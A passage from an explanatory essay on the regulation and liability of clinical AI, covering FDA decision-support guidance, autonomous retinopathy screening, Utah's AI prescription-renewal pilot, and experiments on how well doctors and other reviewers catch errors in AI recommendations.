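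This is a sensible result for the stroke alert. A doctor in a hurry has to trust the tool, so someone else should test it first. Hospitals can still use such alerts under regulation, but the developers are accountable to the FDA.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another version on 29 January. Under its 2022 guidance, a tool that gave a single recommendation was a regulated device even if only one option was medically reasonable. Developers could avoid regulation by adding options that nobody wanted, which made the tool less useful without making it safer.

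The 2022 guidance also covered urgent decisions under the third criterion, which concerned whether the software merely supported the doctor. Urgent decisions now fall under the fourth. The stroke alert is regulated either way, but the new reason is better because the danger comes from the doctor's lack of time to check the alert. FDA adds that automation bias increases when a situation requires urgent action.

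In its examples, the lenient policy can cover software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not software that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. The policy can also cover software that recommends one course of care for chronic low back pain, but not for acute back pain after an accident.

The guidance isn't binding, and the FDA's decision not to enforce a rule doesn't repeal it. A developer with a single-recommendation tool therefore has less legal protection than one whose tool meets all four criteria.

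### Can a doctor review the basis of a language model's answer?

A language model can print a diagnosis with reasons and sources underneath. A doctor can review the basis for the diagnosis if "basis" means the clinical grounds, because she can open the guideline, look up the blood result and see whether they support it. She can't if "basis" means the calculation that produced the answer. The printed reasons may not even describe that calculation, just as a model could have given Dana Brooks a plausible but wrong reason for refusing her loan.

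The statute fits the first meaning better. Doctors use published risk scores without being able to rederive them, and a recommendation can be well supported regardless of how the software reached it. Jim Hotaling, a surgeon at University of Utah Health, gave an example of a checkable output in FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. An AI tool found in a young patient's long record that three male relatives had died of sudden cardiac death before age 40. Hotaling didn't need to know how the tool had found this to check it with the patient, who confirmed it and was then treated for a potentially lethal heart rhythm problem.

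Omissions are much harder to catch. Suppose a language model suggests a diagnosis of heart failure for the man with swollen ankles and cites four accurate facts, but overlooks that he recently started amlodipine, a blood pressure drug that can cause swelling. His doctor checks all four facts and finds them correct. The software can flag that no kidney test is on file, but not that it overlooked an entry. To catch the omission, the doctor would have to read the drug list herself, and if she has to reread the whole record every time, the tool saves little work.

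FDA's request for a summary of the testing is also easier to meet for narrow tools than for general ones. A developer whose tool only assesses suspected heart failure can report how it performed on such patients. A general chatbot may be good at chest pain and poor at rare skin diseases, so a doctor could learn little about a particular case from one accuracy figure. A narrow tool built on a language model could therefore plausibly meet the fourth criterion, while an open-ended one would have difficulty doing so. Experiments on automation bias have tested the separate question of whether doctors actually check the software.

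### LumineticsCore: a diagnosis without a clinician

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and eventually cause blindness. Early treatment helps, but many patients miss their regular eye examinations. LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, lets a primary care clinic test these patients during an ordinary visit. An employee photographs both eyes, and the software checks the images for signs of the disease. In April 2018, the FDA authorised it as the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image.

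The device can return only a few answers. If it detects more than mild retinopathy, it tells the clinic to refer the patient to an eye specialist. If it doesn't, it advises another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no diagnosis.

Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company behind the device, published the main trial with colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at primary care clinics. After standardised training, clinic staff photographed patients' eyes for the software. Certified photographers then took wider images and cross-sectional scans of the same eyes, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded them to establish who had retinopathy.

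The analysis covered 819 people. The software detected 87.2% of those with more than mild retinopathy (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). The researchers had set targets of 85% and 82.5% in advance. The FDA announced slightly different figures, 87.4% and 89.5%.

Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. At the trial's rates, the device finds 87 and misses 13. It also refers 84 patients who don't have the disease, so about half of the referrals are false alarms. These are tolerable because they lead to an eye examination that the patient was probably due anyway. The 13 missed patients are a more serious problem because they may go another year without treatment.

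The trial is now eight years old, and its authors had a financial interest in the device. It also measured agreement with expert graders, not how many people kept their sight. Wolf and colleagues published a later randomised trial, on access to testing, in *Nature Communications* in 2024. They assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to an immediate test by autonomous AI or to the usual referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the referral group. This is good evidence that testing people on the spot gets more of them tested, but nine of the 25 people with an abnormal AI result did not then see a specialist.

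A physician still has to explain the result, make the referral and follow it up, and an eye specialist decides on treatment. The device doesn't test for glaucoma or other eye diseases, so a negative result is no reason to ignore a patient who complains of blurred vision.

The maker, Digital Diagnostics, has said that it accepts liability for the device's diagnostic errors when clinics use it as intended, and that it carries malpractice insurance for them. The American Medical Association, the country's largest doctors' organisation, has asked makers of autonomous systems to do this since 2019. The arrangement is fair because the maker chose the algorithm and the threshold for referral, while most primary care doctors can't reliably read retinal images and so have no way to catch a missed case.

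If the software clears one of the 13 patients with the disease, the maker should be responsible. If the software detects the disease but nobody tells the patient, the clinic should be responsible. But a patient who loses her sight may have both a missed result and an ignored complaint in her file, and the maker's promise to clinics doesn't settle how a court would divide the blame.

### Utah: software that renews prescriptions

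Starting in January 2026, Utah residents could ask an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew their prescriptions. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend specific rules for companies that want to test a product, and its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic's test. The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not start a drug or change a dose.

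*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counts 192 eligible drugs, though other accounts give 190 or 191. The list includes lisinopril for high blood pressure, metformin for diabetes, sertraline for depression, contraceptive pills and the blood thinner apixaban. It excludes controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics.

A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software compares this with data from Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. It then asks her whether the drug is working and whether she has any side effects, allergies, other medicines or recent changes in her health. If everything fits the guidelines, it approves the renewal.

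The software must send the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, conflicting information, a complex case or a possible complication. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI system.

Physician checks decrease in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the software sends the renewal directly to the pharmacy and a doctor reviews it afterwards. After that, doctors review only 5–10% of renewals each month. Doctronic has to demonstrate consistent safety before moving to the next phase, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

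The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news article, still described a doctor's approval as required for every renewal. So nobody has yet shown how well the system works without a doctor checking first.

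### What the first results show

Fierce Healthcare reports results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal for 72 of every 100 requests and escalated the other 28. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, or about 66 of the 72. They wanted more information on the other six or so, and a second doctor reviewed those cases. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The doctors considered 31% of the escalations, about nine of the 28, too cautious.

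The 97% is generous, because second doctors looked only at renewals that the first doctor had questioned. Nobody gave a second opinion on the 66 that the first doctor had approved, which could also have included mistakes. The doctors work with Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. They also judged each case on the information that the AI had gathered, so if it had failed to ask about a new drug, they could have agreed with a wrong decision.

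Even at 97%, about 30 of every 1,000 recommended renewals would have neither doctor's approval. In the third phase, a random 5–10% sample would include two or three of them on average. The state could use the sample to estimate how often the system goes wrong, but this would not help most of the affected patients.

Co-founder Adam Oskowitz says the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after seeing the overly cautious cases. That would save some patients a wait, but a wrong renewal can put someone in hospital, while an unnecessary escalation takes a few minutes of a doctor's time. The company should therefore have to show that a more permissive version doesn't also approve more of the doubtful cases.

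The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports that after about three months the state had heard of no serious safety incidents. This is weak evidence of safety, partly because doctors had checked every renewal first. Even if 250 patients had used the service without serious harm, the true rate of such harm could plausibly be as high as 1 in 80. Outside testers also found weaknesses that someone trying to trick the system might exploit.

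The written terms of Utah's newer agreements are stricter. On 5 October 2026 the state announced three more pilots, including one in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams from photographs of a patient's face. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that Nolla can move to lighter supervision only if doctors agree with at least 95% of its prescriptions and it never misses a case that it must escalate. Doctronic's agreement also tracks how often doctors agree but sets no minimum. Doctronic would fail Nolla's test on its 91% figure and pass on its 97% figure, so the state would have to decide which one counts.

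### Malpractice cover and the terms of service

Doctronic's malpractice policy explicitly covers its AI, according to company officials cited by Medical Economics (2026). The agreement doesn't require such insurance, but it preserves a patient's right to sue and makes the company fully responsible for operating and monitoring the system.

Doctronic's terms of service, by contrast, limit the company's liability. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) identified a clause under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and another that denies any doctor–patient relationship. The terms also cap each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and no longer applying the other two terms to prescription renewals, because the company in effect exercises clinical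 judgement there.

Malpractice insurance pays when the company is liable. If a court enforced these terms, a patient who bled internally after a wrong renewal of apixaban might recover $200, and the insurer would pay almost nothing. A court might well refuse to enforce them against an injured patient, but she would have to litigate that before the court considered whether the renewal was careless. FOX 13 reports that the state has put clearer liability provisions into a newer renewal pilot with the company August AI.

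Under the agreement, the state also won't discipline a clinician for relying on the AI if she is only the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient or another health professional. That makes sense for someone who didn't review the case, but it means the name on the bottle may belong to a person who decided nothing. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla's prescriptions will also carry a clinician's name although no person writes them.

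### Assistive, augmentative and autonomous

The AMA also maintains the codes with which American doctors bill for their services, and it sorts medical AI into three categories by the work that the software does:

- Assistive software detects relevant data without analysing it or drawing conclusions. A program that marks a suspicious spot on a mammogram is a typical example.
- Augmentative software analyses or measures data to produce something clinically meaningful, such as how much blood the heart pumps with each beat.
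- Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion by itself, as LumineticsCore does.

A physician has to interpret the output of assistive and augmentative software and write a report. The AMA divides autonomous software into three levels. At the lowest level, the software suggests a diagnosis or treatment, which takes effect only if a physician acts on it. At the next, it starts the diagnosis or treatment but alerts the physician, who can override it. At the highest, it starts treatment and a physician has to step in to stop it. Doctronic's first phase resembles the lowest level, while renewals that go straight to the pharmacy would be closer to the highest.

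These categories don't determine who is liable, and they don't match FDA's criteria. The program that marks a mammogram is only assistive, but FDA's criteria make it a device because it analyses an image. The categories do affect how insurers pay. Since 2021, LumineticsCore has had its own type of billing code, for retinal imaging with an automated result.

The law firm Holland & Knight describes a federal proposal to create a separate Medicare payment category for software-based clinical services in 2027, with 21 codes that include retinal AI for diabetic retinopathy. The firm warns that paying for each use could drive up volume, since another test costs the maker almost nothing. Patients may benefit from wider use of a yearly eye test, but a fee for each approved prescription renewal would give the company a reason to approve more.

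### Who answers for an error

| Arrangement | Who reaches the conclusion | Who most plausibly answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support for a doctor | The doctor | The doctor and her employer; possibly the developer if the software was defective |
| LumineticsCore | The device | The maker for the result; the clinic for the photographs, referral and follow-up |
| Doctronic, first phase | The software recommends and a doctor approves | The company and the reviewing doctor |
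| Doctronic, later phases | The software | The company; the named prescriber is shielded from state discipline |

Decision support leaves the doctor in the weakest position. The law keeps the tool unregulated on the assumption that she can check it, and that assumption also makes it easy to blame her when she doesn't. If the chart summary omits a drug allergy and she prescribes that drug, a court will probably ask why she didn't look at the allergy list, even if her workload left her little time to do so.

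LumineticsCore has the clearest division of responsibility, but that division depends on the task being narrow. The software checks one kind of image for one disease and has a short list of possible answers, so its maker can estimate how many errors it will have to pay for. A company that accepted liability for every answer from a general medical chatbot could not make a comparable estimate, and an insurer might exclude the risk altogether.

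Doctronic gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to renew a prescription, but the right answer can depend on any other drug or illness the patient has. In the later phases, nobody else will have examined most cases before the pharmacy fills the prescription, so the value of the company's promise will depend on its terms and its insurance.

### What doctors object to, and the replies

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. It argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because someone has to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions each time. Without that reassessment, patients may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

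The state replied the next day that doctors were reviewing every renewal and that it would not suspend the pilot. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy added that ordinary practice is often less careful than the board suggests. Doctors covering for colleagues work through queues of refill requests with limited review, and Utah pharmacists may already, without asking the prescriber, give an emergency refill of up to 30 days or the last quantity dispensed.

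This reply is reasonable, but the office's own memorandum weakens it. The office accepts that a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine her, while the AI has only a text conversation. It also accepts that a patient's full record matters most in long-term illness, the pilot's main target. Even so, it recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, partly because a strict requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor.

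The office argued that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which records matter most. This seems inconsistent with the list, which includes metformin even though the same memorandum says kidney tests are relevant to it. The office also proposed requiring recent laboratory results for apixaban and two similar drugs, and removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. HealthDay reports that the state has since dropped two drugs.

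The board also objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing answered that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan beforehand. But *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that none of the five AI specialists on the board that oversees the programme is a doctor. The state appears to have accepted the criticism. It has set up a joint working group with the licensing board, and a physician chosen by that board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

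John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, says that AI practising medicine alone must meet the same high standards as humans, and he doubts that it can. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, doesn't oppose AI prescribing but wants testing comparable to a doctor's training and licensing. The American College of Physicians (2026) has urged the licensing board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. Doctronic's agreement lacks the independently set pass mark of a medical examination, though the company can reply that its three phases are a comparable test and that a doctor's licence doesn't require a review of her first 1,250 patients.

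Federal regulators could fill that gap. The FDA's guidance treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device, and a system that tells patients whether they can have their drugs seems to fit that description. Yet *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

Supporters' best argument is that some patients would otherwise get no medicine. The state cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and missed medication may contribute to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of that problem to difficulty getting a prescription, but he includes patients who can't afford the drug, and a faster renewal won't make it cheaper. The state had no robust evidence of benefits after three months because it planned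 to measure most of them in later phases.

Michelle Mello, who also led the paper on AI in health insurance, thinks the pilot deserves thoughtful analysis. But in Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, she points out that patients who skip a refill visit may miss preventive care, such as a clinician noticing a lump or an overdue vaccination. Counting wrong renewals would not measure this loss. Doctronic's agreement preserves some visits by limiting how many times a patient can renew a drug without seeing a clinician. Patients who have no doctor lose no visits, so the pilot's effect on preventive care depends on how many of its users would otherwise have made an appointment.

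## What experiments show about people who review a machine's recommendation

The laws that let only a clinician deny care, and the FDA policy of not regulating software whose recommendations a clinician can check, depend on the reviewer being able to tell when the software is wrong. Researchers test this by giving professionals cases with known answers and making some of the software's recommendations wrong. These experiments, most of which involve doctors, suggest that reviewers miss a large share of the errors and also reject a good deal of correct advice.

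### What a day of reviewing achieves

A hypothetical insurer's software proposes 1,000 denials a day, of which 50 (5%) are wrong. The reviewers catch 40% of the wrong denials, so they stop 20 and the other 30 go out to patients. At six minutes a file, the review takes 100 hours a day, or five hours for each wrong denial stopped. At 1.2 seconds a file, ProPublica's figure for Cigna, it takes 20 minutes, but the reviewers presumably catch almost nothing.

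Keeping someone like Ruth Adler in her nursing facility is probably worth five hours of a doctor's time, but that much time would be hard to justify for Laura's AUD 250 of spoiled food.

Now suppose the reviewers also overturn 4% of the 950 correct denials. That adds 38 wrong approvals to the 30 wrong denials, so the insurer makes 68 mistakes a day, compared with 50 without review. Reviewing has made the decisions less accurate, but it may still be the right policy, because a wrong denial usually hurts a patient more than a wrong approval hurts an insurer.

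Reviewers also catch fewer errors per hour when the software makes fewer of them. If only 1% of 1,000 proposed denials were wrong, the same 100 hours of review would stop four wrong denials. Without any human review, an insurer that cut its software's error rate from 5% to 3% would send out 30 wrong denials.

### Doctors who check a tool's answers

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a tool they built to answer dermatology questions and cite guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer with its sources and could change their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

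The study's counts also make it possible to work out how well the doctors checked the tool:

| | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| CORA wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

The doctors caught 31 of CORA's 92 errors, or 34%. They also gave a wrong final answer in 67 decisions where CORA was right, nearly always because they kept their own wrong answer. CORA alone would have scored 87.5%, about five points more than the doctors who used it.

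In all 31 decisions where a doctor caught CORA's mistake, the doctor had the right answer before seeing CORA's. In another 44 decisions, the doctor's first answer and CORA's were both wrong, and so was every final answer. This is worrying for Ruth's doctor, who reads a half-page summary before she has formed an answer of her own.

These were exam-style questions, and CORA ran on a fairly weak open model, Llama 4 Scout. When it ran on GPT-5, CORA scored 93.0% on a larger set of similar questions. With a more accurate tool, the doctor has fewer errors to catch and more chances to reject correct advice.

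Training in AI doesn't seem to be enough to protect doctors from being misled by its wrong advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, describe a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

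In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points across all six cases. The flawed advice contained errors in only three of them, so if the errors lowered scores only in those three, the gap there was about 28 points.

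The trial can't show how much of that gap is automation bias, because no group worked without AI. Even a doctor who ignored a wrong recommendation would tend to score lower than one who received a correct one, since she had less help. Another experiment, with 223 health professionals, comes closer to isolating the bias. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below baseline. The same review reports that people defer more to software as its output gets harder to check.

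The best-known earlier experiment found a much larger effect. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

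The researchers made up those suggestions rather than taking them from an AI system. As in the Pakistani trial, errors were also far more common than they would be in a tool that a hospital would buy. Reviewers may be less alert when errors are rare, so they may catch a smaller share of them in practice than in these experiments. But a doctor with a real patient has more reason to be careful and can ask another question.

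### When the software does better alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments on people and AI in many fields in a 2024 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone where people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

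Language models have since moved many diagnostic tasks into the second group, at least on paper. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors access to GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that among 50 physicians, those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, which is not a significant difference. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

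Doctors working with AI did better in later trials. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper that introduces a benchmark for AI second opinions, summarises two of these trials. In one, doctors who used GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer. In the other, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

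This doesn't yet show that hospitals or insurers should remove the doctor. A written test case contains the facts that matter because its author put them there. In Ruth's file, somebody has to notice that the nurse and the physiotherapist disagree, and phone the facility to find out why. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a commentary in BMJ Digital Health & AI, concedes that such studies don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. It adds that many of the participants had never used advanced generative AI, so some of their difficulty may go away with practice.

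But the results do show that human review can make outcomes worse when reviewers overrule good advice, which undermines one common defence of it, that a second check can only help.

### Bankers and recruiters who kept their own preferences

Lenders and employers want a reviewer to catch discrimination as well as factual errors. In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers do so in an experiment with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

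First, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, and they received money to invest and chose how much of the proceeds to pay back. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these applicants and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to. A recruiter earned more if the chosen applicant had done more sums, and a banker earned what the chosen applicant had repaid.

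Some professionals chose without a model's advice. Others had advice from either a "fair" model, which ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told them which model they had and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

People were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, so the warning made no apparent difference. They had somewhat favoured women without AI, but discriminated against women and Italians with the generic model. The fair model removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias.

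Yet these people were far from obedient. Even when the model clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, and found that most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either model. (That comparison probably flatters the models, because the researchers had trained them on the same applicants.)

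A lender's reviewers could therefore overrule the software all the time, and so look independent, while the software's bias still affects who gets a loan. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had presumably trusted the advice too much. The bankers gave it too little weight to benefit from its accuracy, but enough for its bias to affect their decisions.

The 13 professionals interviewed afterward put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override the software, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The EU AI Act requires that an overseer be able to override a system, but this rule doesn't provide that guidance or feedback.

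### Summaries and insurance claims

Participants in all of those experiments received a recommendation. Much less is known about people who receive only an AI-written summary, although the British government has run a useful pilot.

Home Office officials who decide asylum claims read interview transcripts that can exceed 50 pages. In 2024, some of them tried a language model that summarises the transcripts. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares 334 cases handled with the tool and 95 without it. Staff with summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less on the transcripts, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. A quality check on a sample of decisions found no difference between the groups.

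That is less reassuring than it looks, because specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The caseworkers therefore never received the summaries that would have tested them. None of those interviewed felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions, but this is weak evidence, since people can't easily notice the effect of a fact they never saw.

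The Home Office rolled the tool out fully in April 2026, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a critical briefing from the campaign organisation Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London. At the pilot's error rate, 1,000 cases would produce 90 faulty summaries. Whether that matters depends on how many staff still read the transcript and how many of the faults the specialists would still remove.

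Medical summaries have a similar weakness. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on AI summaries of patients' charts. They liked the summaries overall, but the inaccuracies they found were more often missing or confusing information than invented facts. One summary did describe a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the record said "moderate".

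People also leave things out of summaries. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated both kinds of summary on simulated patient records and found 11 inaccuracies in the AI's and 12 in the clinicians'. A nurse who wrote Ruth's summary by hand might also have missed the physiotherapist's note. This counts in favour of the software, but it doesn't justify a reviewer reading only the summary.

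No study has compared insurance denials, or denials later reversed, with and without AI, according to a research team led by Michelle Mello, quoted in the Becker's article *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say*. The team would also like to know how long reviewers spend on the files they deny, but insurers have not disclosed this.

An insurer could run the missing experiment fairly cheaply by randomly giving half its reviewers the summary and recommendation, giving the other half only the records, and asking independent doctors to judge a sample of the results. Until somebody does, the medical trials are the best guide, but they may be too optimistic. The Pakistani doctors had more than 12 minutes for each case, knew that researchers would mark their answers, and did not work for an employer that saved money when they agreed with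 the software.

### Does a review rule make a flawed system look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 40 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Drawing on earlier evidence of this kind, he concluded that people generally can't do what these policies ask of them. He also argued that if the oversight doesn't work but everyone assumes it does, the policy lends legitimacy to a flawed system. An agency can then adopt software that it would not have trusted to act alone, and both the agency and the supplier can blame the reviewer when the software fails.

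Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify the use and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works, and that the public should have a chance to review both.

Green wrote about governments, but the incentive is much the same for a private company like the invented insurer. If a regulator is satisfied because a doctor reviews all 1,000 denials, the insurer has little reason to reduce the software's error rate from 5% to 3%, although that would prevent as many wrong denials as the 100 hours of review.

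In *Who's really in the loop?*, published in *The Lancet* in June 2026, Abulibdeh and colleagues make a similar argument about medicine. They call human review "symbolic reassurance" more than real protection, for three reasons: AI can spread existing inequities on an unprecedented scale, a single supposedly neutral reviewer won't notice harms to people disadvantaged in several ways at once, and clinicians work under constraints that prevent a serious check. They propose treating AI as one voice in a clinical discussion, letting communities suspend harmful systems, and moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

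Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, give an example of the pressure on a single doctor. An ultrasound shows a lump in a patient's thyroid that the doctor thinks is a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor agrees with the tool, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrules it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she faces liability if the lump turns out to be cancer. She might therefore order the biopsy even if she is confident in her own reading.

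Defenders of human review reply that these failures come from badly organised review. In *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen name four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. These conditions closely resemble the legal idea of meaningful human involvement. Green could answer that an organisation that meets all four gives up much of the time saving that made the software attractive.

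There is also good evidence that review sometimes works very well. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is probably because a doctor who dictated a note or was present at the appointment knows what the note should say. That fits the CORA study, where the only doctors who caught errors already had the right answer. Omissions remained harder to spot.

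Human review can protect some patients, and the critics go too far if they deny this. Stopping 20 wrong denials a day matters a great deal to those 20 patients. But Green is right that a regulator shouldn't count the review as a safeguard until somebody has measured what reviewers catch. A reviewer who has never met the patient and starts from the software's summary is much worse placed to catch mistakes than a doctor correcting her own notes.

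### Changing how people review

If prior knowledge makes a reviewer useful, the obvious remedy is to have her decide before she sees the recommendation. Ruth's doctor would read the records and write down a provisional answer before opening the software's recommendation. This protects her from the summary's framing and records what she thought on her own.

The evidence for having reviewers decide first is mixed. Everett's trial found improvement with either order. The CORA doctors all answered first, but they still gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where CORA contradicted it with a wrong one. Research on "cognitive forcing", making people stop and think before they accept a conclusion, is also mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists a study whose title says it can reduce overreliance on AI, but a 2014 controlled trial cited in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*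 (2026) found such strategies ineffective against bias in diagnostic reasoning. Deciding first also takes most of the time the summary was supposed to save.

Some Home Office staff said they saved little time because the summaries did not show where each fact came from. But showing sources can also mislead reviewers. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 decisions where none of the cited sources seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so the questions with persuasive sources may have been harder. Still, a link to the nurse's entry would have made the summary of Ruth's file more convincing without revealing the physiotherapist's entry.

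*AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate. Adding visual explanations to the advice did not remove the effect.

Warnings about individual cases look more promising. A follow-up to the Pakistani trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors trained in AI recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on benchmarks, along with a traffic light and a score for each recommendation. The score was the average of ratings from three other language models. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't, although the plausible range is 1.4 to 13.9.

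Such a cue takes the reviewer almost no time to read, which makes it attractive to an insurer with 1,000 files a day. But it can't reveal an error that all the models share. If none of them received the physiotherapist's note, the light beside Ruth's refusal would be green, and her doctor would be more confident in a wrong answer than without the light.

Much less evidence supports requiring reviewers to write their own reasons. It should help in principle, because a doctor who has to explain why Ruth can manage at home needs to find out how well she walks. The rule would have to cover agreement as well as disagreement, unlike the form that let Ruth's doctor agree with one click. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) identifies badly aligned incentives as a general cause of overreliance on AI. Reviewers could also ask a language model to write their reasons, so an insurer would need to check that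 the reasons refer to facts in the records.

Planting known errors would at least measure how often reviewers miss them. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to scans of ordinary bags. An insurer could slip one deliberately wrong denial into each reviewer's files every day and withdraw it before any letter goes out. After 20 working days, a reviewer who caught 8 of 20 would have a measured catch rate of 40%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Twenty reviewers together would give 400 planted files, enough to estimate the team's rate to within about five percentage points. The insurer could therefore judge the review process long before it could fairly judge any one reviewer. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, including missing pages, or reviewers could score well by spotting the wrong things.

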